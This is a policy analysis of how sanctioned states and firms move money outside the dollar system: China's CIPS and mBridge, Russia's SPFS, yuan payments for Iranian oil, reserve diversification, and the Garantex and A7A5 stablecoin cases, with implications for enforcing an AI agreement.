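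CIPS started with 19 direct and 176 indirect participants, China Daily reported. By the end of August 2026 it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, and about 5,300 banks in 192 countries were using it, according to People's Daily Online's *الصين توسع شبكة المدفوعات عبر الحدود بشكل متزايد* (2026). In June 2025, six foreign banks, including First Abu Dhabi Bank and South Africa's Standard Bank, agreed to become direct participants, according to the Shanghai government's *China launches RMB-denominated letter of credit service* (2025).

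Suppose a small bank in Nairobi needs to pay 5 million yuan to a toolmaker in Shenzhen. It might keep yuan in an account at Standard Bank and instruct Standard Bank to make the payment, probably over SWIFT. Standard Bank would then pay the toolmaker's bank through CIPS. The money would not pass through New York, but SWIFT would have a record of the instruction.

In *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions*, Steil reports that SWIFT messages accompanied an estimated 80% of CIPS payments in 2022. CIPS has its own messaging system, but only direct participants can use it. The number of direct participants rose from 139 to 193 between 2024 and early 2026, so Steil infers that large volumes of messages have moved off SWIFT, and he expects this to weaken American sanctions. He is probably right that Washington will see less of this traffic, but he does not measure how many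 messages have moved, and FXC Intelligence reports that a large proportion of CIPS payments still use SWIFT. Moving messages off SWIFT also does not reduce a bank's need for a dollar account.

### What CIPS volumes measure

CIPS handled 182.8 trillion yuan ($27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, according to a Bloomberg calculation in Ifeng's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). That was more than the 180.2 trillion yuan it handled in all of 2025. The 2026 volume averages about $135 billion per working day, or roughly 6% of what CHIPS handles in dollars.

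Most of the growth behind these records has ordinary causes, though people sometimes read them as a sign that more money is escaping American sanctions. Ifeng cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that bond investment makes up 46% of cross-border yuan transactions, more than any other use. Iran's oil exports in 2023 were worth about $53 billion, or some 375 billion yuan. If buyers had paid for all of it through CIPS, they would have added about half a day's traffic to the year's total.

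In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the average daily value of CIPS payments reached a record 920.5 billion yuan. Observers cited by FXC Intelligence linked the surge to oil sales in yuan and to reports that Iran was demanding yuan tolls from ships in the Strait of Hormuz. An economist at Standard Chartered also pointed to the yuan's stability and the growing number of participants. The average was about 150 billion yuan a day higher than a year earlier. Over three days, that adds up to more than Iran's oil revenue for all of 2023, so payments to Iran can explain only a small part of the increase. By May the average had dropped to 674 billion yuan.

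Some payments for sanctioned goods never enter CIPS, because the buyer and the seller's front company both have accounts at banks inside China.

CIPS settles only yuan, and banks that use it can refuse customers. Large Chinese banks turned away Russian payments in 2024 even though CIPS could have carried them. Many of CIPS's direct participants also have large dollar businesses, so they still have reason to avoid anyone on OFAC's lists.

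### SPFS and the warning to foreign banks

The Bank of Russia began developing SPFS in 2014, when some Western politicians wanted to cut Russian banks off from SWIFT. Like SWIFT, it carries only payment instructions, so a foreign bank that receives one must still be willing to make the payment.

At first SPFS served only Russian banks. It became more useful abroad in 2022, when Western governments removed ten major Russian banks from SWIFT. By 2024 more than 160 foreign institutions from 20 countries had joined, including some from Armenia, Cuba and Central Asia, according to a Russian news agency cited in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Donovan, 2025).

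OFAC responded in November 2024 with an alert to foreign banks. OFAC considers SPFS part of Russia's financial services sector, and the 2021 order it later used against the Diegelmanns lets it list anyone operating in that sector. Joining SPFS can therefore be enough to get a bank listed, even if the bank joined before the alert. The December 2023 order on Russia's arms industry, by contrast, requires the Treasury to identify a transaction or service. The alert's rule is much easier for compliance officers to follow, because a bank knows whether it has joined.

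SPFS had 573 participants in mid-2026, down from 584 in 2024, according to a Bank of Russia document reported in Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026). The American warning may have contributed to the decline, but most participants are Russian, so closures or mergers among Russian banks could also explain it.

Russia has been trying to connect SPFS with CIPS so that its banks can send payment instructions to Chinese banks without SWIFT and settle in yuan. Donovan expected Chinese fears of secondary sanctions to hinder the plan.

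### mBridge

mBridge lets banks pay each other in central bank digital currencies, which are digital forms of money that a central bank issues and stands behind. The central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates developed it with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization in Basel that central banks own.

Suppose a trading company in Dubai owes 50 million yuan to a maker of solar panels in Shenzhen:

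1. The company pays dirhams to its bank, which exchanges them with the Emirati central bank for digital dirhams on the platform.
2. The bank trades these for 50 million digital yuan held by another bank. The platform makes both transfers at the same moment or makes neither, so neither bank can pay and receive nothing.
3. The Dubai bank sends the digital yuan to the Chinese company's bank. All the participants share one ledger, which now records the new owner, and the payment is final.
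4. The Chinese bank exchanges the digital yuan for ordinary yuan at the People's Bank of China and credits its customer.

The two banks don't need a correspondent bank, and no bank in New York learns of the payment. A newer service links mBridge to China's interbank currency market, which automates the currency exchange in the second step. Bank of China's Hong Kong arm used it to trade offshore yuan for Hong Kong dollars on the service's first day, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中銀透過mBridge完成離岸人民幣兌港元即期交易*.

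The BIS left mBridge in October 2024, saying that it had "graduated out", and denied that politics played a role. But Russia was then promoting a platform called "BRICS Bridge" as a way around sanctions. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute explains in *Testimony of Martin Chorzempa before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026) that the similar name made mBridge more controversial, although the two projects were unrelated. China has in effect led mBridge since the BIS left.

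Saudi Arabia joined as an active participant in 2024 and left on May 13, 2025, after finishing a trial, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20260920)* (kiffmeister, 2026). The departure became widely known only in September 2026. In July of that year, *Chinese bank touts digital currency platform's largest transfers yet* (Wu, 2026) still counted Saudi Arabia as a member, along with Macau.

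Little information is public about how much money mBridge carries. A deputy governor of the People's Bank of China said that by November 2025 it had handled 4,047 transactions worth 387.2 billion yuan, averaging about 96 million yuan each. The digital yuan made up 95.3% of the value. To Chorzempa, this suggests that the other members use the platform to trade with China and rarely with each other.

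By late June 2026 mBridge's total had passed 600 billion yuan, Wu reported, which is less than CIPS handled on an average day in May. But mBridge is growing quickly from this small base, and in June a Bank of China branch used it to send 11.3 billion yuan ($1.7 billion) for a corporate client in one payment. China was preparing a commercial launch that month, according to PYMNTS's *China Takes On Swift With New Cross-Border Payment System* (2026). It also signed up 26 banks for a separate platform for payments in digital yuan (Li, *China accelerates digital yuan push as 26 banks join new cross-border platform*, 2026).

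mBridge works only for currencies whose central banks have joined, so it offers no way to get dollars or euros. The members also have their own relations with Washington to protect. An Emirati bank that used mBridge to pay a sanctioned company would still risk its dollar accounts if American officials found out, although they would have fewer records to find it with.

### BRICS plans and what exists

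BRICS is named for Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and its newer members include Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Its members have discussed a common currency, the BRICS Bridge platform for settling trade in several national currencies, and BRICS Clear, a system for holding and settling securities. At their October 2024 summit in Kazan, the leaders described their cross-border payments initiative as voluntary and non-binding, and agreed only to study whether BRICS Clear was feasible. That year GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership* called BRICS Bridge "more of an unfulfilled promise than an awakening reality".

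The BRICS group has a working development bank, but it lends for projects and does not process trade payments. It also needs to borrow from international investors, and it paused new business in Russia within days of the 2022 invasion, citing "uncertainties and restrictions".

The payment arrangements that BRICS members actually use are mostly bilateral. India lets banks from 22 countries, including Russia, hold special accounts for trade in rupees. Russia has linked its Mir payment cards with Iran's card network. A joint system would be harder to build because the members want different things. Russia and Iran need a way around sanctions now, while India and Brazil want to protect the large amount of business they do in dollars. India also has little reason to help its rival China spread the yuan.

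### Paying for a cargo of Iranian oil in yuan

An Iranian oil seller does not need any of the newer systems to get paid. Suppose an independent refinery in eastern China buys a cargo for 800 million yuan, roughly $120 million:

1. The refinery signs a contract with a trading company in Hong Kong that an Iranian exchange house controls. The papers describe the oil as Malaysian.
2. The refinery tells its bank, a small local one, to pay 800 million yuan into the trading company's account at another bank in mainland China. China's domestic payment system settles the transfer.
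3. The exchange house in Tehran records in its books that the money belongs to the Iranian seller.
4. The trading company pays 150 million yuan to Chinese manufacturers for machinery and vehicles, which they ship to Iran.
5. It moves the other 650 million through more front companies, which exchange it for dirhams, euros or dollars to pay suppliers outside China.

The split between the last two steps is based on Donovan's figures for 2023, when Iran earned about $53 billion from oil exports and imported about $10 billion of Chinese goods. She concluded that Iran might have to launder the other $43 billion through the global financial system to use it. This is probably an upper limit, because her import figure may omit Chinese goods that reach Iran through the UAE, and Iran can also pay Chinese contractors or leave money in China.

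Washington can do little about the payment in the second step if the refinery's bank has almost no dollar business. The trading company's bank may be more vulnerable. Donovan mentions speculation that large Chinese banks unknowingly handle accounts for Iranian front companies. Such a bank would have a strong reason to close the account once the Treasury identified its owner. The machinery makers probably use large banks too, since they sell worldwide.

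Shipping the oil also depends on companies that Washington can threaten. Mainstream marine insurers need dollars and Western reinsurance, so they avoid Iranian oil, as do most reputable tanker owners. Ayres and Tsering note that an American law, the Stop Harboring Iranian Petroleum Act, also targets insurers and financial firms that support the trade. Iran therefore uses the "shadow fleet" of old tankers with hidden owners and often doubtful insurance. According to Donovan, this fleet had grown to 17% of the world's oil tankers by early 2025. The pressure on mainstream insurers and shipowners thus makes Iranian exports riskier and more expensive but does not stop them.

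Iran is most exposed at the fifth step. Once a front company exchanges yuan for dollars, the money passes through an American bank. FinCEN's data on shadow banking come from such payments. Payments in dirhams and euros don't pass through New York, but the Emirati and European banks that handle them need dollar accounts.

### Why sellers avoid holding yuan

Iran would not need the fifth step if it could use yuan everywhere. China's capital controls are the main obstacle to that. Beijing limits how much money people and companies may move across its border, so a foreigner who buys Chinese bonds cannot be sure of getting the money out in a crisis. Chorzempa thinks loosening these controls would do more for the yuan than anything else China could do. China's leaders have repeatedly declined to go that far because they want to be able to stop money from flooding out and destabilizing their banks.

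Trade imbalances cause another problem. A country that sells more to China than it buys accumulates yuan. A Saudi oil exporter, for example, has dollar debts to repay and wants to buy goods and investments from many countries, so it would have to convert most of the yuan it received. Russia had a similar problem with rupees after 2022, when it sold India far more than it bought. In May 2023 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, complained that Russia had billions of rupees in Indian banks that it could not use.

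Most countries have the opposite problem and are short of yuan, because China sells them more than it buys from them. China's central bank can lend them yuan through currency swaps with their central banks. In June 2026 it had 32 such agreements worth 4.5 trillion yuan, but foreign central banks had drawn only 132.8 billion (about 3%), according to *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding, 2026).

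Yuan holders also have too few places to keep their money where they can sell quickly and take it out. Deposits in the main yuan markets outside mainland China reached a record in early 2026, but they totaled only 1.8 trillion yuan (about $270 billion). Foreigners held 10.4 trillion yuan (about $1.5 trillion) of stocks, bonds, loans and deposits inside China in June 2025, according to the People's Bank of China. Foreign holdings of US Treasury securities alone exceed $9 trillion. Yuan contracts that protect investors against changes in interest rates are also scarce. Chorzempa reports that the yuan accounts for only 1% of trading in such contracts, less than the Swedish krona or the South African rand.

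These obstacles reinforce each other, since a currency that few people use costs more to exchange, which discourages others from using it. The same process could work in the yuan's favor. Chorzempa warns that a gain in one use could set off sudden gains in others, so the slow progress so far does not reliably predict how the yuan would do after a major shock.

### Whether a sanctioned state needs a full substitute

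A sanctioned government needs only a payment channel that carries enough money to buy what it wants most, even if the yuan never replaces the dollar. Small Chinese banks with few links to the dollar already provide such a channel for part of China's trade with Russia and Iran. Chorzempa and Spielberger (2025) do not consider the yuan a serious contender to become a leading international currency, but they advise American and European policymakers to consider countering China's use of it in relations with individual countries.

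A system like mBridge may also be more valuable than its small volumes suggest. Chorzempa points out that commodity exporters have a reason to try Chinese systems on a limited scale, so they can keep trading if the United States imposes sweeping sanctions on China. Until then, they have no reason to use these systems heavily, because dollars are cheaper and more useful. A backup that carries 0.2% of China's cross-border yuan payments in a normal year could carry much more in an emergency.

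The channel also needs banks willing to use it, as Russian importers found in 2024, and governments can sometimes provide them. In May 2024 Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping reportedly agreed to authorize special banks near the border to serve Russian importers, according to GIS Reports.

The usefulness of a narrow payment channel outside the dollar to a violator of an AI agreement depends on where the violator buys its equipment. A Chinese developer buying Chinese chips could pay by domestic bank transfer, without CIPS or any other cross-border system. A developer in another country could buy Chinese chips with yuan if it had a way to earn or borrow them. A developer that needed chips from Taiwan would probably have to pay in dollars, or find an intermediary willing to take yuan and hide the buyer's name.

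Beijing would have considerable control over any violator that relied on yuan payments. Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, writes in *China's Building Blocks for an Alternative Monetary System* (2026) that in the yuan system "Chinese entities supply, Chinese entities absorb, and Chinese infrastructure clears". If China belonged to the agreement and wanted to enforce it, Beijing could block those payments more easily than Washington could. If China opposed the agreement or was itself the violator, the other members would have to rely on threats to Chinese banks' dollar business.

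## How far the world has moved away from the dollar

China's payment systems are growing quickly, but most of the world uses the dollar about as much as it did 25 years ago. De-dollarization means a fall in the dollar's share of reserves, trade invoicing, payments or lending. Only its share of reserves has clearly declined over the long term.

Central banks hold reserves of foreign currency to pay for imports and to support their own currencies in a crisis. The dollar's share of these reserves fell from 71.1% in 2000 to 56.8% at the end of 2025, according to Prasad's *Features and Fragilities of the International Monetary System* (2026). The latest IMF figure, for the second quarter of 2026, was 56.7% of $13.22 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar's Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). Most of the dollar's loss went to smaller currencies, such as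 the Canadian and Australian dollars, rather than to any single rival. The euro's share rose only from 18.3% to 20.3% between 2000 and 2025, and the yuan's reached 2%.

The best source on currency trading is a survey that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) conducts every three years, most recently in *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025). SWIFT publishes data on the currencies of the payments it carries messages for, and Voronoi's *Charted* (2026) gives SWIFT's figures for August 2026. The economist Emine Boz and colleagues (2022) collected data from more than 100 countries on the currencies in which exporters bill their customers. Federal Reserve economists estimated the dollar's share of international bank lending in *The International Role of the U.S. Dollar* (2023).

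| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dollar's share of reserves** | 71.1% (2000) | 56.7% (second quarter of 2026) | Prasad; EconoTimes |
| **Currency trades with the dollar on one side** | 89.9% (April 2001) | 89.2% (April 2025) | BIS |
| **Dollar's share of SWIFT payments** | 29.7% (January 2012) | 52.1% (August 2026) | SWIFT; Voronoi |
| **Exports invoiced in dollars** | About 40% (early 2000s) | About 40% (2019) | Boz and colleagues |
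| **International bank lending in dollars** | About 60% (2000) | About 60% (2023) | Federal Reserve |
| **Yuan's share of China's own cross-border payments** | Almost zero (2010) | More than half (2025) | China's foreign exchange regulator |
| **Central banks' gold** | About 33,000 tonnes (2000) | 36,553 tonnes (2025) | World Gold Council; Prasad |

The data on invoicing and lending are the oldest. Hoffman's *China is coming, slowly, for the dollar* (2026) reports more recent Atlantic Council figures, which show that the dollar still dominates trade, though the yuan's share is growing.

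### Why the measures disagree

A central bank can sell US government bonds and buy Canadian ones in an afternoon, but currency traders cannot drop the dollar so easily. Few dealers exchange Malaysian ringgit directly for Turkish lira, so a bank making that exchange usually sells its ringgit for dollars and then sells the dollars for lira. Both trades count toward the dollar's share of currency trading. Because every trade involves two currencies, the shares of all currencies add up to 200%.

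Heavy trading in dollars can also reflect doubts about the dollar. The BIS survey took place in April 2025, just after President Trump announced large tariffs. Many investors who owned American assets were arranging to sell dollars later at a fixed price, to protect themselves if the currency fell further, and these trades added to the total.

SWIFT's figures exaggerate the dollar's rise. In 2023 European banks began using new types of messages that SWIFT leaves out of its statistics, which reduced the euro's measured share and raised other currencies' shares, as Prasad explains. The dollar's share also depends on whether the figures include payments inside the eurozone. In May 2026 it was 50.7% with those payments and 59.1% without them, according to SWIFT's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026).

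SWIFT's data leave out many yuan payments. Ding reported that Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, put the yuan's share of global payments at 6% to 7% when he included CIPS and transfers within banks, compared with 3% to 4% in SWIFT's data. Even the higher figure is far below the dollar's share.

The yuan's share of China's own payments is much higher, but that figure includes foreigners buying Chinese bonds and Chinese investors buying shares in Hong Kong. The yuan's share of China's goods trade was a little under 30% in 2024. That is still a big change for the world's largest exporter, which settled almost all its trade in foreign currencies before 2009.

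The reserve figures leave out dollars that governments hold through other institutions. Brad Setser and Alex Etra write in *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that the world's reserves have barely grown in ten years, while state banks and public pension funds have bought enormous amounts of foreign assets. China's banks report $3.3 trillion of foreign assets, almost as much as its central bank holds. About 70% of the commercial banks' offshore foreign currency assets are in dollars, compared with 55% of China's official reserves in 2019, the latest year for which it has disclosed a figure. State banks with large dollar holdings therefore have more to lose from American sanctions than the reserve figures suggest.

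### A falling share without any sales

The IMF reports reserves in dollars, so the dollar's share changes whenever exchange rates do. Suppose the world's central banks hold $60 in dollars and other currencies worth $40. If the dollar loses 10% of its value against the others, those currencies are now worth $40 ÷ 0.9, or $44.44. The dollar's share drops from 60% to 60 ÷ 104.44, or about 57.4%, even though no central bank has sold dollars.

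The dollar fell sharply in the second quarter of 2025, after the tariff announcements, and its reported share of reserves dropped by about 1.5 percentage points. In *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*, Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025) attributed nearly all of the drop to exchange rates.

Exchange rate changes can also hide sales of dollars. Bank of America estimated that central banks moved almost a full percentage point of their reserves from dollars to euros in the second quarter of 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Bank of America* (2026). The dollar's share in IMF data fell by only about half a point that quarter, from 57.18% to 56.70%. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but the estimate is among the clearest recent signs of active selling.

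Prices distort the figures for gold even more. Central banks' gold was worth $2.2 trillion at the end of 2020 and $5.1 trillion at the end of 2025. Prasad calculates that 96% of this increase came from the price, which rose from $1,895 to $4,311 an ounce. The tonnage rose by only 3.5%, though central banks in emerging economies added about 15%. The World Gold Council's estimates of purchases are higher because they include unreported purchases by central banks.

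The IMF leaves gold out when it calculates each currency's share of reserves. By Prasad's figures, including gold would lower the dollar's share at the end of 2025 from 57% to 41%. If gold had stayed at its 2020 price, the share including gold would have been 49%, so half of this apparent retreat from the dollar comes from the higher price of gold that central banks mostly owned already.

### Do sanctions make countries diversify?

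In *Bucking the Buck* (2023), the political scientist Daniel McDowell argued that sanctions make the dollar politically risky, and that governments use it less once the United States sanctions them or they expect it to. He compared the number of executive orders imposing American sanctions on each country with changes in its reserves, and added case studies of governments such as Russia's and Turkey's. Sanctioned governments tended to buy more gold and adopt more anti-dollar policies, but they had less success moving their trade to other currencies. A central bank can change its own reserves, but trade depends on thousands of companies and their foreign customers.

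Russia cut the dollar's share of its reserves from about 46% at the end of 2017 to 16% in mid-2021, and bought euros, yuan and gold. This gave it much less protection than it had hoped. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union, Britain and Japan joined the United States in freezing about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, most of which was in Europe.

*Gold as International Reserves* (Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell, 2023) also found that central banks held a larger share of their reserves in gold after the main issuers of reserve currencies imposed financial sanctions on their countries, and that the effect was stronger when several issuers acted together. This makes sense, because a country that fears only US sanctions can switch to euros, but one that also fears EU sanctions needs an asset that neither can freeze. Half of the ten largest annual increases in a central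 bank's gold share since 1999 were in countries under sanctions that year or the year before. The European Central Bank's 2025 review of the euro's international role reported that gold's share had risen more since late 2021 in countries politically close to China and Russia.

Sanctions can also change the currency that companies use. *Exorbitant Privilege and Economic Sanctions* (Chupilkin et al., 2023) uses Russian customs records to show that the yuan's share of Russia's import invoices rose from about 3% in 2021 to 20% by the end of 2022. Some companies in third countries also switched to the yuan, especially where the local central bank could borrow yuan from China's. But this was an extreme case, since Russia had lost much of its access to dollars and euros.

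None of these studies can fully separate the effect of sanctions from that of hostility, because a quarrel with Washington may lead a government to buy gold and also bring sanctions against it. Russia also mines gold, so its central bank had a convenient supply. Still, given the size and timing of the changes after 2014 and 2022, sanctions very likely caused much of the shift in the countries they hit.

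Those countries are too few to move the global total much. In a 2024 update for the IMF, Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell found no statistical sign that the dollar's share of reserves had begun falling faster, despite the freeze on Russia's reserves two years earlier. Half of the decline in the dollar's share since 2000 had happened by 2007, when OFAC's lists were far shorter. The new euro explains much of that early drop.

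### Tariffs, debt and American politics

Recent worries about the dollar have causes other than sanctions. Federal debt reached $39 trillion in May 2026, about 125% of a year's economic output. Prasad also lists threats to the independence of the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, and weaker checks on the president. Investors used to accept noticeably lower interest on long-term US government bonds because the bonds were safe and easy to sell. By several measures, that advantage has shrunk.

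*For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars* (Mann, 2026) reports on a survey of 90 central banks and wealth funds in which, for the first time, more planned to reduce their dollar holdings over the next ten years than to increase them. La Tribune's *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l'or et l'euro* (2026) reports that only 5% of central banks' reserve managers planned to add dollars, compared with 16% for euros and 32% for gold, and links the change to protectionism, geopolitical tension and unstable policy. A government that plans to diversify may still fail to find anything as convenient as the dollar.

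Central banks' purchases give some indication of their motives. A government that fears joint Western sanctions gains little from euros, as Russia discovered, and would prefer gold stored at home. A government worried about American tariffs or debt has good reason to buy euros. The shift that Bank of America estimated for 2026 therefore fits concern about American policy better than fear of another joint freeze. But euros would offer some protection against sanctions that Europe opposed, so a central bank could have both motives.

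Sanctions mainly worry countries that might face them, while tariffs and debt also affect allies, so if close American allies began selling dollars on a large scale, sanctions would be an unlikely main cause. So far, foreign investors as a group have not moved out of dollars. By Prasad's count, their share of the US government debt held by private and foreign investors fell from 58% in 2014 to 38% at the end of 2025, mainly because Americans bought most of the new debt. The share has risen slightly since 2022.

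### Leverage depends on the best alternative

The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger have built models of how a powerful country uses trade and finance to coerce others. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), events happen in roughly this order:

1. Each government decides how much to protect its economy from pressure, for instance by subsidizing a domestic payment system.
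2. Companies and banks choose which services to use. A financial service becomes more useful as more people join it, so most of them choose the largest.
3. The powerful country makes a demand and threatens to cut off anyone who refuses.
4. A target gives in if complying would cost it less than being cut off.

The powerful country can demand at most the difference between what the target has now and what it would have with its best alternative. That difference can shrink even while the target keeps using dollars.

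The bank in the earlier example would drop a $20 million customer once it saw more than a 1% chance of losing its $2 billion of dollar business. If a yuan system would let it keep $1.5 billion of that business in an emergency, it would stand to lose only $500 million and would keep the customer until the chance exceeded 4%. This change would not appear in any currency statistics if the bank had never sent a payment through the yuan system.

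Leverage also falls unevenly. Suppose a country buys a share *s* of its financial services from the United States and its allies, and the rest elsewhere. In a standard version of such a model, losing the Western services multiplies the country's cost of finance by

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily one supplier can replace another. If σ is 2, this simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). A country with a 90% share would see its costs rise tenfold. At 80% they would rise fivefold, so the first ten points of diversification would cut the multiplier in half. Going from 60% to 50% would only reduce it from 2.5 to 2.

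A small country could therefore gain considerable protection while barely changing the global figures. If it accounted for 1% of the world's financial business, cutting the Western share of its own business from 90% to 80% would lower the global Western share by 0.1 percentage points. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger estimate that American power depends mainly on finance and China's on manufacturing. They conclude that countries could become much safer by finding other suppliers in a few key sectors, without splitting up the world economy.

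In the model, heavy use makes coercion less effective. The more a government expects Washington to demand, the more it will spend beforehand on alternatives. Each new user makes an alternative better for everyone else, including countries that did nothing to build it. The United States might therefore do better by promising to use its power sparingly, if other countries believed the promise. Washington would find it difficult to convince them, since a new president can drop the promise. If the United States used sanctions for many lesser disputes before an AI agreement existed, it might have less leverage left to enforce one.

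The model assumes that the threat is believable, but the United States has repeatedly avoided sanctioning large Chinese banks because of the damage it would suffer. It also assumes that governments can foresee demands and prepare for them, and its estimates rely on how buyers switch suppliers in ordinary times. In a sudden crisis, a bank's backup system might not work, or its customers might refuse to use it. That would leave Washington with more power than the formula implies, at least for a while.

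Many economists expect the dollar to keep its position because of the same network effects. Beth Hammack, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, said in March 2026 that the dollar's share of reserves may have peaked but that she found it hard to imagine major changes soon (Cleveland Fed's *Remarks for the Panel* (2026)). The United States also has $60 trillion of bonds outstanding, more than China and the eurozone combined. Foreigners also face what Prasad calls the dollar trap, in which abandoning the dollar would reduce the value of the trillions of dollars of American assets they still held.

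This is a strong argument that the dollar will remain the world's main currency, and it is compatible with the models. It is a weaker argument that American leverage will last. Small Chinese banks already give Iran and Russia a way around the dollar, even though the yuan makes up only 2% of global reserves. China's large banks still seem to have poor alternatives to the dollar, since many continue to turn away Russian customers even though they can use CIPS.

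## Cryptocurrency and stablecoins in the Garantex and A7A5 cases

Companies that banks turn away can still pay each other in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency, usually the dollar. The company Tether issues the largest stablecoin, USDT. It promises to redeem each token for a dollar and holds US government debt and other assets to back that promise.

Suppose the Turkish importer that owes a Malaysian supplier $1 million decides to pay in USDT:

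1. The importer pays lira to a cryptocurrency exchange in Istanbul and receives one million tokens at its address, which works like an account number without a name attached.
2. It signs an instruction, using a secret key, to move the tokens to the supplier's address.
3. A network of computers checks that the signature is valid and that the address holds enough tokens, then records the transfer on a shared ledger called a blockchain. This usually takes a few minutes at most.
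4. The supplier keeps the tokens or sells them to an exchange in Kuala Lumpur for ringgit.

When one company pays another in Tether's tokens, the record of who holds the tokens changes, but Tether's reserves don't move. No correspondent bank handles the payment, so nobody in New York checks the companies' names against OFAC's sanctions list.

But Tether can still intervene. The USDT software includes a list of blocked addresses, and once Tether adds an address to it, the network rejects any transfer of USDT from that address. The exchanges at either end can also refuse to buy or sell the tokens. Because the ledger is public, an investigator who learns who owns an address can see every payment to or from it. The main difference from a bank payment is that a bank in New York checks names before it pays, while Tether can stop a transfer only if it already knows which address to block.

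### Garantex after its listing

Garantex was a cryptocurrency exchange founded in 2019 and registered in Estonia, but it operated mostly in Moscow. Estonia withdrew its license in February 2022, and OFAC put it on the SDN list that April. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia-Based Hydra, World's Largest Darknet Market* linked more than $100 million in Garantex transactions to criminals and illegal online markets, including nearly $6 million to the Russian ransomware gang Conti.

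The listing barely slowed Garantex down. Its customers traded rubles for tokens, so it had no correspondent account to lose. American exchanges had to refuse its transfers, but Garantex moved its funds to new addresses every day to keep the exchanges from recognizing them. By March 2024 American and British investigators were examining more than $20 billion of USDT that had reportedly passed through Garantex since the listing. Tether didn't adopt a general policy of freezing addresses on OFAC's list until December 2023, and the policy was little use against addresses that changed daily.

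On March 6, 2025, the US Secret Service seized Garantex's web domains while German and Finnish police seized its servers. American authorities already had copies of those servers, including the customer and accounting databases, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*. They also froze more than $26 million and charged two administrators. Garantex suspended its services and told customers that Tether had blocked wallets worth over 2.5 billion rubles.

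The U.S. Justice Department thanked Tether for its help and put Garantex's transactions since 2019 at no less than $96 billion. The frozen money was less than 0.03% of that, because a freeze affects only what an exchange holds at that moment. The freeze still helped close Garantex, which needed those tokens to pay its customers.

Tether is based in El Salvador but has good reason to cooperate with Washington. It holds more than $100 billion of US government debt, and losing access to those reserves would probably destroy it. Like a bank with a large dollar business and a few Iranian customers, it gains very little by protecting any one user.

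Garantex's customers and business soon moved to a new exchange, Grinex. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Grinex and renewed its sanctions on Garantex. By then Grinex had handled billions of dollars in transactions, according to The Record's *US updates sanctions on Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex*, and customers who had lost money in the seizure had received the same amount in a ruble token called A7A5.

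### A token that Tether cannot freeze

A7A5 went on sale in early 2025, shortly before the Garantex seizure. The Kyrgyz company Old Vector issues it, and the Russian payments firm A7 is behind it. PSB, a state-owned bank that serves Russia's arms industry, holds the rubles that back it. None of these companies would freeze a token at Washington's request, and all had already lost, or never had, the dollar business that gives Washington influence over Tether.

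A toolmaker in Shenzhen has little use for rubles, whether in a bank account or as a token. *Episode 4*, a podcast from the London defense think tank RUSI, describes how Russian importers can use A7A5 to get USDT. An importer buys A7A5 with rubles, exchanges it for USDT and sends the USDT to the supplier. The importer can keep its savings in A7A5 and hold USDT for only a few minutes, which gives Tether much less time to find and freeze the USDT. But the importer still needs someone willing to give up USDT for A7A5, and the supplier still receives a token that Tether can freeze.

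PSB's chairman, Pyotr Fradkov, said in August 2026 that A7A5's turnover since its launch was almost $140 billion, with up to 2,000 payments a day (Илюхин, *Оборот рублевого стейблкоина А7А5 достиг $140 млрд*, 2026). FinCEN counted more, at least $179.1 billion between February 2025 and June 2026 (EconoTimes, *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network*, 2026).

FinCEN's total for A7A5 works out to about $10.5 billion a month, slightly more than the value of China's exports to Russia, which was about $10.2 billion a month in the first half of 2026. It is very unlikely that all of A7A5's volume was trade, because a token can change hands many times for other reasons, such as when an exchange moves it between its own addresses or when speculators buy and sell it. If two addresses send the same $1 million back and forth ten times, the ledger shows $20 million of transfers,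 even though both balances end up unchanged.

The blockchain analysis company Crystal Intelligence removed such round trips and measured only the net flow, which peaked at $2.37 billion in March 2026 and fell to $68 million in June. Netting might also remove some real payments, such as when a company receives tokens from a customer and soon sends the same amount back to settle another bill. The true volume of trade is therefore uncertain, but it was probably a small fraction of the headline totals.

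### Sanctions or a hack?

The 2025 American sanctions covered Old Vector as well as Grinex, and the European Union banned transactions in A7A5 that autumn. Yet the token's net flow peaked seven months after the American sanctions. It collapsed because hackers stole about $14 million from Grinex in mid-April 2026 and the exchange suspended operations. Crystal found that net flow fell 88%, from an average of $65.2 million a day in the 90 days before the shutdown to $7.8 million a day afterward, and that the drop came exactly at the shutdown.

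The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal reported in July that trading had fallen by 96% and attributed the drop to sanctions. Sanctions may be partly responsible, because they had discouraged other exchanges from listing A7A5, and Grinex was one of very few places where holders could exchange it for rubles. A7A5 would have survived the loss of Grinex if it had traded on dozens of large markets.

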